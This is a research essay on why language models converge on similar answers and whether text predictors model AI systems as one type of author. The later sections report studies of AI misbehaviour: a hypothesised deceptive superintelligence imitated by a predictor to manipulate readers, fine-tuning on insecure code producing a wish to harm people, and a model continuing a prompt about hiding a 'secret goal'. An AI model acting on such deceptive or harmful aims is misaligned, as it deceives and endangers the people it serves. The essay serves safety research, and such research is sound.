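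Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. RL-Zero models kept 93% of the variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. When the researchers counted only correct answers, between less than 10% and 83% of the loss remained, depending on the task. In story writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, the final Think model told more similar stories in more varied words. The average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

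That result may explain an apparent disagreement with *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which attributes most of the collapse to preference optimization. The study followed Mistral 7B through the two stages of Zephyr's training, SFT and then preference optimization. At each point, the researchers drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by shared words. All ten answers fell into one group for no questions with the base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after preference optimization. The average number of groups is a steadier measure, and it fell by about 0.6 at each stage. Grouping by words would also miss the kind of narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found, where the ideas become uniform but the wording does not.

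### Adding metaphors to the fine-tuning data

Fortier and colleagues next tested whether SFT creates a preference or only reveals one. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from *LIMA*, none of which asked for a metaphor, and added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". These 30 avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images the model might use for them. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, but had no clear favourite for hope.

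Since the data contained none of these images, Fortier and colleagues infer that the base model already tended to produce them and needed only to learn the format. They tested this by adding one more metaphor per topic and training again. A single example with the model's most common image raised that image to between 48% and 92% of the answers. An example with its sixth most common image had little effect, leaving that image at 1% to 12%. An example with an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the sandwich appeared in the answers only when the data contained five to seven copies of the example.

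These results came from fine-tuning with LoRA, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with full fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model used its most common image. The first column of percentages was calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Topic and favourite image | Format examples only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
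| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The food images again never appeared, which supports the idea that SFT builds on a model's existing preferences. But the model's usual images became less common in every row of the last column. Photographs fell from 79% to 32% after training on a single metaphor about a cupcake, though the model never used the cupcake itself. Some of the decline may be variation between training runs. If not, one example can weaken a preference considerably without replacing it.

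Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their sandwich experiment contradicts the second part. Five to seven copies are a tiny share of about 1,000 examples, and a collection of hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT answers could easily repeat a favourite image that often. The researchers acknowledge that they changed only individual examples and did not test a shift in the data as a whole, which is what training on another model's answers involves.

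Claude also acted as a teacher in the experiment, since it wrote the added metaphors, including the 30 that taught the format. Those 30 left out the test images, but that did not remove every other trait of Claude's writing. In an earlier experiment, student models learned to call themselves Claude from answers that never contained the name. Some of the preferences that the format examples seemed to reveal could therefore have come from the examples themselves. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 30 metaphors written by people.

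### Prompting base models

In the last part of the study, Fortier and colleagues gave base models, with no fine-tuning, the beginning of a metaphor to complete. They used three versions of the prompt. The basic version only introduced a metaphor about the topic. The second listed three familiar metaphors first, such as life as a journey. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the basic version to imitate an assistant.

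Llama's metaphors for time varied with the basic prompt, including a rubber band and a worm, but 87% compared time to a river with the assistant's greeting. The table shows each base model's most common image in the assistant version.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
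| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a base model can repeat itself as much as an assistant does, but weaker evidence that pretraining makes different models alike. All three models mostly used the same images for doubt and language, and their images for hope all involved light. But for time, the topic with the strongest preferences, OLMo and Qwen mostly used a different image from Llama.

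Later training changed the favourite metaphor. The paper prints one answer about time from each of the 12 trained copies of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and all 12 compare it to a river. Three of those answers come from models built on the OLMo base model that had chosen a thief 85% of the time. Three answers are a very small sample, and the prompts differed, but the shift is what one would expect from other assistants' answers. Pretraining alone can't explain it, but training on answers from OpenAI's models could, as could a fine-tuning format that favours a different one of the base model's habits.

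Llama's most common metaphors changed too. After fine-tuning with the 30 format examples, it compared language to a map more often than to a bridge, and nostalgia to a photograph more often than to a time machine. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several competing preferences and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears. Their other trials support this. With three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the answers about time used a river and 17% a thief. With three less conventional ones, the river's share fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images. A base model continues a list of clichés with another cliché, so an assistant's greeting may simply make a cliché more likely.

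### Where a base model could have learned its favourites

These images of time are much older than language models. Isaac Watts's hymn of 1719 describes time as "an ever-rolling stream", and Milton called it "the subtle thief of youth". Developers also train their models on much of the same human writing. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgments, notes that many leading models may use overlapping collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It would therefore be unsurprising if models shared a preference for comparing time to a river.

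Word frequency does not explain the preference, however. Parikh found that the models' most popular answer was also the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but it made up four of 828 answers about vegetables. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular one would have received an average of 12% of the total instead of 63%. Pretraining could still be the source of the preference, because people who write "potato" are mostly not giving an example of a vegetable. A better test would count how often people give each answer to that kind of request. Fortier and colleagues also report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict the favourite images, but they did not examine the text further.

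Results in other languages don't settle where in training the shared habits arise either. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 among one model's answers to a prompt, compared with 0.657 among different people's. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people in every language tested except Basque. The researchers reject the idea that convergence is only a product of English-centred pretraining or reinforcement learning. But a model uses the same weights for every language, so a preference learned in English could appear in the others.

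The main difficulty with tracing the favourites to human writing is that Fortier and colleagues' three base models date from 2024 and 2025, so their pretraining text could contain assistants' answers. "Sure! Happy to help." is a natural way for a ChatGPT transcript to begin, and a base model trained on enough of them might continue with ChatGPT's favourite metaphor. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge, and the researchers suggest that its pretraining text may have included more assistant-like writing.

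### Base models from before ChatGPT

A base model with no AI-written text in its training data would separate the two explanations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes a close candidate, OpenAI's davinci-002, which the researchers believe was the last of the models they tested to be trained without text from earlier language models. Each model continued the first 500 words of a human text, and the researchers compared its continuation with the real one on six dimensions of style.

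Davinci-002 stayed fairly close to the human writers. It did especially well on a dimension where most models failed, which measures whether a text spells out what it refers to or relies on the situation to make that clear. Its texts still shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a much newer model, matched the human writers most closely overall. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two halves of the human texts. If AI-written pretraining text had changed how base models write in general, Llama should have been further from the human writers than davinci-002.

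The test has three limits. Llama is a far stronger model than davinci-002, which could hide a small effect of contamination. More importantly, every prompt was 500 words of human prose, which a good predictor would not be expected to continue like an assistant. The model could have assistants' habits that appear only with certain prompts, as the metaphors did. The benchmark also measures grammar and style, not favourite ideas.

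*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model separated more fully from the modern web, because it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The separation is imperfect, since an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the current one has some details of the Second World War. The project also trained a second base model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers the pair for controlled comparisons. Levine and colleagues do not report giving both models Fortier and colleagues' prompts, which would be a simple way to test whether the river appears without modern web text.

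Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI-written text is in the training data of recent base models. Even an accurate estimate of its share of the web would not give its share of a training set, because developers filter web pages and some add generated text on purpose. DeepSeek, for example, acknowledged that V3's training data included OpenAI models' answers from the web, but did not say what share they made up.

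Recent base models have clearly learned something about assistants from such text, since they often give an assistant's name as their own. It is much less clear that they learn the ideas that assistants produce most often. Generated text made up 40% of Phi-4's pretraining mix, yet the model's one-word answers were the least conventional in Parikh's survey, even with the least random sampling. However, Microsoft generated much of that text for teaching purposes, so it may have had little in common with chat transcripts.

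### The tastes of judges

Talkie's later training provides some evidence about the judges. For the first round of fine-tuning, Levine and colleagues took examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books instead of modern chat data. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for preference optimization, and Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles".

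So a model can pick up the habit of writing lists, one of the assistants' best-known, with no modern teacher in its first round of fine-tuning and almost no modern text in pretraining. The judge could teach talkie this habit by giving higher marks to answers that contained lists, without writing any itself. The evidence is a single remark about one model, with no count of lists, and other explanations are possible. Cookbooks and manuals also contain lists, and the researchers used machine-generated prompts, some of which may have called for lists.

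*LIMA*'s grading instructions rewarded headings and bullet points, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* linked overused words to human feedback. According to Parikh, *Artificial Hivemind* also showed that automated judges and reward models (models trained to predict people's preferences) favour the most common outputs.

Even a slight taste for familiar answers can have a large effect. Preference optimization of the kind used for Zephyr aims at the distribution

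$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its state after SFT. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but the judge's score rises slightly with how probable an answer already was, so that $r = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$. Then

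$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Zephyr's developers set $\beta$ to 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, training cubes the model's old probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, to a thief in 20%, and to four other things in 10% each. After this training, it would use the river in 84% of its answers and the thief in 11%.

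The effect on the resemblance between models depends on where they started. The table shows how often two such models would choose the same image.

| Favourites after SFT | Before preference optimization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both models prefer the river | 24% | 72% |
| One prefers the river, the other the thief | 20% | 18% |

A preference for the familiar thus makes models more alike only where they already favour the same thing. This fits the stage experiments, in which SFT first brought models' choices closer together and preference optimization then narrowed the range of their answers. It would also explain why models diverged in their use of stock openings and headings. If one developer's model already used them more than another's, the same kind of judge could strengthen each model's existing habit.

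### How much each cause can explain

No experiment has varied the four causes separately, so nobody can give a meaningful percentage for each. Their contributions also differ between phrasing, layout and ideas.

The open models of 2023 probably sounded like ChatGPT mainly because they were trained on answers from the same teacher models, and Sun and colleagues' shared-teacher experiment supports this. For current models from competing companies, this explanation is strong only where there is independent evidence of a teacher. A shared teacher should also produce similar openings and closings, but these are among the features that differ most between current models.

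Human writing in the pretraining data best explains the range of ideas that models share, and some of the ideas they use most, such as doubt as a shadow. It does not explain why models' answers are so much more alike than people's, or why OLMo's metaphor changed from a thief to a river. Fine-tuning and the judges' preferences must explain those. In the only pair of models where anyone has measured the effect, preference optimization removed about a third of the remaining difference in meaning, and part of that reduction came from each model repeating itself. The judges' preferences may explain more of the models' frequent use of lists, though the best example is a single remark about talkie.

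Of the possible causes, AI-written text in pretraining has the effect that is hardest to measure. It can explain why a base model can name ChatGPT, but it seems to have had little effect on how base models continue ordinary human prose. Its contribution to the ideas that recent base models produce most often could be anything from negligible to substantial. That will remain uncertain until someone tries the same prompts on a base model trained without any assistant answers.

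## Whether a text predictor would treat AI writing as the work of one kind of author

A new base model is pretrained on a great deal of AI-written text, as well as what people have written about AI. Most of the AI text doesn't identify its author, but inferring the author helps the model predict how a document continues, so training favors that inference. The model might treat ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors as one type of author, as several types, or as several varieties of one type. This matters for safety because a model trained on accounts of one AI behaving badly might predict the same behavior from the others.

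### How predicting text rewards inferring its author

Suppose several types of author wrote the training text. If $x$ is a document so far, the best possible prediction for its next token $t$ is

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, p_k(t \mid x)$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that an author of type $k$ wrote $x$, and $p_k$ describes how that type would continue. A predictor that ignores the first factor averages over authors who could hardly have written the text, and its loss is higher. It need not calculate the sum explicitly, but training favours weights whose output comes close to it.

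In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, but the network wasn't told who wrote it. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the articles the network generated fitted an A-type author throughout and 33% a B-type author, close to each type's one-third share of the training articles.

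A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states, recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the state at the fifth token. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. He cites a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and setting that neuron's value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

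Whether a text predictor distinguishes two AI models depends on how much their continuations differ and on whether the predictor has the capacity to learn the difference. Telling apart two authors who would continue every text in the same way would not improve its predictions.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered how author inference would affect a predictor capable enough to do useful research. A developer might try to get a good paper from the model by supplying a title and first paragraph, which it would continue as the most likely author of such a paper. They worry that the most likely author of excellent work will increasingly be an AI. They give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people, but a sufficiently strong game in 2022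 almost certainly came from a chess program.

They also give a small example with text. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI. When they added the words "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed them with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the top instead, it filled in "[Sophia]". The bland paragraphs it had written may have made it more likely to predict an AI author, or the phrase may suggest an AI author when it comes at the end of an article. However, OpenAI had already fine-tuned this model as an assistant, which could have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

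An AI author is dangerous if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer might ask the predictor for a complete solution to AI alignment dated a year from now, which people are very unlikely to produce in that time. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predictor might assign a higher probability to a deceptive superintelligence having written the document to manipulate its readers, and then imitate that author as well as it can. The training data need not contain any text by such an AI, since the predictor only has to assign some probability to its existence.

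Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a superintelligence of this kind already exists, and 1 in a million that people will write the document. If the superintelligence would certainly write it, the odds are 100 to 1 that it is the author. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would write this particular document, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of people. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely the hypothetical AI is to write exactly what the developer asked for. The chess example needs no such assumption, and it is a much better reason to expect predictors to imitate AI authors of some kind.

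Hubinger and colleagues considered removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that a model would learn never to predict an AI author. They doubted that this would be enough, because any AI-written text that got through would contradict that rule, and because a capable AI could get people to write what it wanted. They were also unsure how well "predictor" still describes models trained on human feedback.

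### A two-level example

Take an invented predictor that knows of ten AI models, each the author of 1% of all documents, while people write the other 90%. A document begins with a sentence that is 100 times likelier from any of the ten models than from a person. The models then have a combined weight of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, and people have a weight of 0.9, so

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{10}{10 + 0.9} \approx 92\%$$

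The opening does not favour any one of the models, which remain equal at about 9% each. Now let the rest of the document be 400 times likelier from model A than from each of its nine rivals, as small differences can make it after 300 tokens. Among the ten models, A's share rises to

$$\frac{400}{400 + 9} \approx 98\%$$

A's overall probability also depends on how likely a person was to write the rest. The table uses the same low probability of this for A and its rivals.

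| Author | Before reading | After the opening | After the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9.2% | 97.6% |
| Each of the other nine models | 1% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| All ten models together | 10% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| People | 90% | 8.3% | 0.2% |

If a person were as likely as A to write the rest, perhaps because A uses plain prose, A would still have 98% of the probability among the models but only 52% overall, and people would have 47%.

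So near the beginning, this predictor continues the document as an average of ten AI models, and later almost entirely as A. It doesn't need a category called "AI" to do this, because ten unrelated hypotheses that happened to share an opening would give the same numbers. A general category makes a difference when the predictor learns something new about one model that could also apply to the others.

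### One type, many types, or families within a type

A text predictor might treat AI writing as the work of one kind of author because assistants have much in common, including noun-heavy grammar, overused words and recurring ideas. Some detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers also recognize text from other companies' models. Much of what people write about AI, from films about rebellious computers to newspaper warnings, is about AI in general. A predictor with limited capacity could therefore do well by learning the common features and ignoring the differences.

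However, treating all AI models alike adds to a predictor's loss at every token. Two models might differ at each token only as much as a fair coin differs from one that lands heads 60% of the time. A predictor that always averages the two would then lose about 0.005 nats per token compared with one that is given the author's identity, or 1.5 nats over 300 tokens. One that infers the author from the text would lose at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats in total, however long the text is. The reduction is a tiny part of the total loss, but it recurs in every long AI-written document, so a large enough predictor should eventually learn separate types, at least for the model families whose text is most common in its training data.

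The third possibility combines the two, with a general AI type that contains more specific families. A predictor organized this way can handle an unfamiliar model by starting with what most assistants do and adjusting as it sees more of the model's text, as the invented predictor did within a single document. This seems the most natural arrangement for data with both shared and distinctive features, though a network trained by gradient descent might not organize its knowledge so neatly.

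The three positions disagree about how far one model's bad conduct should colour predictions about another. Let $m$ be the rate of misconduct that a predictor expects from AI models before it has read about any of them. It then reads a long record of model A, whose actual rate is $a$. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of its uncertainty about AI models in general and $\omega^2$ the variance between families, its best linear estimate for a model from an unknown family is

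$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \omega^2}\,(a - m)$$

All of A's bad reputation carries over if there is one AI type ($\omega^2 = 0$), and none of it does if the types are unrelated ($\tau^2 = 0$). The table uses $m = 1\%$ and $a = 41\%$, and sets the two variances equal for the third position.

| Position | Prediction for a new model with no record | Prediction for a model with an equally long record at 1% |
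|---|---|---|
| One AI type | 41% | 21% |
| A separate type for each family | 1% | 1% |
| A general type with families inside it | 21% | Close to 1% |

If AI authors form families within one general type, one AI's misconduct mainly affects predictions about models that the training data hardly covers. A company's next model is one of these when its pretraining begins, unless the predictor connects it with the company's earlier models.

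### Asking models who wrote a text

Researchers have often tested recognition by asking assistants whether they wrote a text, or which model did. The early results conflicted. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of other models and people, and that this ability was associated with preferring their own text when they acted as judges. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Davidson and colleagues, in which models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it.

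Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, about 100 and 500 words. Every model then chose the author of each text from a list of all ten. Overall accuracy was 10% to 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves, depending on the length. When asked only whether they had written a text, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered no.

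The reasoning that some models wrote out before answering suggests that they relied on reputation and quality instead of evidence about style. It often described GPT and Claude as top models and credited them with the best writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but Gemini had written it and used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. This resembles the inference in the chess example, where good work points to the authors best known for it. Ignorance of their own names doesn't explain the models' answers, since nine of the ten named their family correctly whenever the researchers asked who they were. The exception, GLM, called itself Claude half the time.

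The leading models of late 2026 do far better. Desai and colleagues found that they rarely mistake the company behind a text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but often attribute smaller companies' texts to Claude. These results suggest that models can learn to tell families apart when they have seen enough text from each, and that they attribute text from unfamiliar models to a familiar family. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models also recognized some partners' families in conversation, and were better at recognizing their own.

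*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 70B Instruct decides whether a text is its own. The model identified its own one-sentence news summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and almost never did so for human ones. The probability was about the same for summaries by its base model, so its answers may have depended on whether it could have written the text. G. then instructed the model to write and judge summaries as 22 characters. In its ordinary role as the Assistant, it identified summaries it had written as a librarian as its own with a probability of 0.89, and those it had written as a pirate with a probability of 0.05.

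When the model played a distinctive character, the best predictor of its answer about whether it wrote a text was how much more certain it was about the text in that role than as the Assistant. G. interprets this as an approximate likelihood-ratio test between "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this". No other character worked as well as the comparison. The evidence is correlational, and because one model wrote all the characters' texts, it can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude would count as the same Assistant. Still, it suggests that assistant training gives a model one default idea of an AI author.

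That default may not exist in a base model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain five assistants were about the next token when reading their own and each other's answers to 20 prompts. Every assistant was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was no less uncertain when reading the Llama assistant's answers than when reading other models'. In OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. The base model could still have recognized whose text it was reading, because it can make different predictions for two authors and be equally confident in both.

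### Looking for an AI author inside the models

A predictor might distinguish AI authors without being able to answer questions about them, so some researchers have used probes on models' internal states. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained probes on the states of Llama 3 8B as it read human and machine text. They repeated this across several subject areas, languages, generating models and writing tasks. The probes pointed in similar directions, and 10 to 100 training examples were enough for strong results. The texts of each generating model also formed their own cluster, and human and machine text remained separable within it. This resembles the pattern that a general AI type with families inside it would produce.

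In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gives two reasons for caution. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions on three sets of German texts: chat messages, local news and textbook summaries. AI models instructed to imitate particular people's style had written many of the chat messages and news texts. The table shows AUROC values converted from the paper's sensitivity scores, where 0.5 is the result of guessing. The values for probes and answers are medians across models.

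| Judge | Chat messages | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.89 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Probes on the models' states | 0.83 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |
| Base models' own answers | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Post-trained models' own answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The probes work well, but counting words works at least as well. Even a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors, before the network had processed them, reached 0.85 on the chat messages. A probe can therefore succeed without finding a concept of an AI author, because the words alone contain enough information. The same objection applies to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which trained a classifier on models' internal states to separate their own news summaries from human ones.

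The second reason is that the direction changed with the kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on news to the chat messages, the median AUROC fell to about 0.37 for the Gemma models, which means the probes tended to rank human messages as more machine-like than AI ones. Probes trained on chats tended to rank news correctly, but only weakly. Much of the disagreement may be because Quaremba and colleagues trained their probes on more varied data, while Laubrock's messages were only 25 words long and many were disguised. If there is a general AI type, it is probably less uniform than a single direction would imply.

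Most of the post-trained models wrongly treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship in the chats. Reinhart and colleagues did find this dense style in assistants, but the AI-written messages here used more verbs. The models seem to have applied a general association between dense style and AI writing to text that didn't fit it. This tendency isn't universal. One base model, Qwen3, already showed it before any assistant training, while OLMo 2 did the opposite after fine-tuning.

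A model's answers can also understate how well it distinguishes AI writing from human writing. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own. Yet Opus's confidence ratings were generally higher for AI messages than for human ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

A better test for an AI-author feature in a base model would be to change the feature and see whether the continuation changes, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia. Laubrock cites a study by Ackerman and Panickssery that did something similar with an assistant and found an internal direction that could alter which texts the model claimed to have written. But that result concerns a model's claims about itself, while a base model's representation of AI authors would have to show in how it continues AI-written text.

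### From style to aims

Recognizing an AI's style is different from drawing conclusions about its aims. In the earlier notation, with $B$ for the event that the text goes on to show harmful aims,

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_k P(B \mid k, x)\, P(k \mid x)$$

The recognition tests and probes measure whether a model can estimate something like $P(k \mid x)$, the probability that author $k$ wrote text $x$, but not $P(B \mid k, x)$, the probability it gives to that author then doing $B$. A predictor could identify Claude perfectly without predicting that Claude will behave badly.

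The best evidence that models connect behavior with aims comes from fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training a model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$.

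In some experiments, training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. Almost the same training data didn't have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. One explanation is that a programmer who inserts flaws unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the model's character changes accordingly, while writing insecure code on request doesn't imply bad intentions. The difference between the two results is hard to explain by style alone, but it concerns what a model infers about its own character, not about other authors.

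Other observations suggest that models also draw on ideas about AI in general. When Marks and colleagues started a Claude Opus 4 response with a thought about hiding its "secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, and Claude's training probably never rewarded it. But because the prompt called for a secret goal, the result shows only that the model could draw on the stereotype.

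In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. More documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Part of the difference survived later training. Descriptions of other AI systems thus affected a new model. We would expect this if the model treated AIs as a single type or as families within a general type, but not if it treated them as completely separate types. The experiment doesn't show whether one named family's misconduct would affect predictions about another named family.

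A predictor might learn something different from text written by AI systems than from those documents, which were about AI. People wrote most of the famous stories about murderous computers, in ordinary human prose, while much AI-written text consists of polite answers to harmless questions. The word "AI" could therefore suggest a villain even if an assistant's style suggests a helpful author. Marks and colleagues report a result from Lu and colleagues that fits the more favourable association. An internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

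Assistants are also no longer pure predictors. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the model's task. Heads meant solving a probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while in a set of such tests its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Predicting users' messages gives no reason to favour heads, so results from assistants may reflect their own preferences as well as what they expect of an author.

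Researchers could test the link between style and aims by pretraining models on text by two invented AI families with different styles, along with reports of misconduct by only one family. They could then give the models unlabeled text in each style and compare the continuations. If harmful continuations became more common for both styles, but more so for the style of the family in the reports, the models would have learned a general type of AI author and distinguished the families within it. None of the experiments described here combines these steps.
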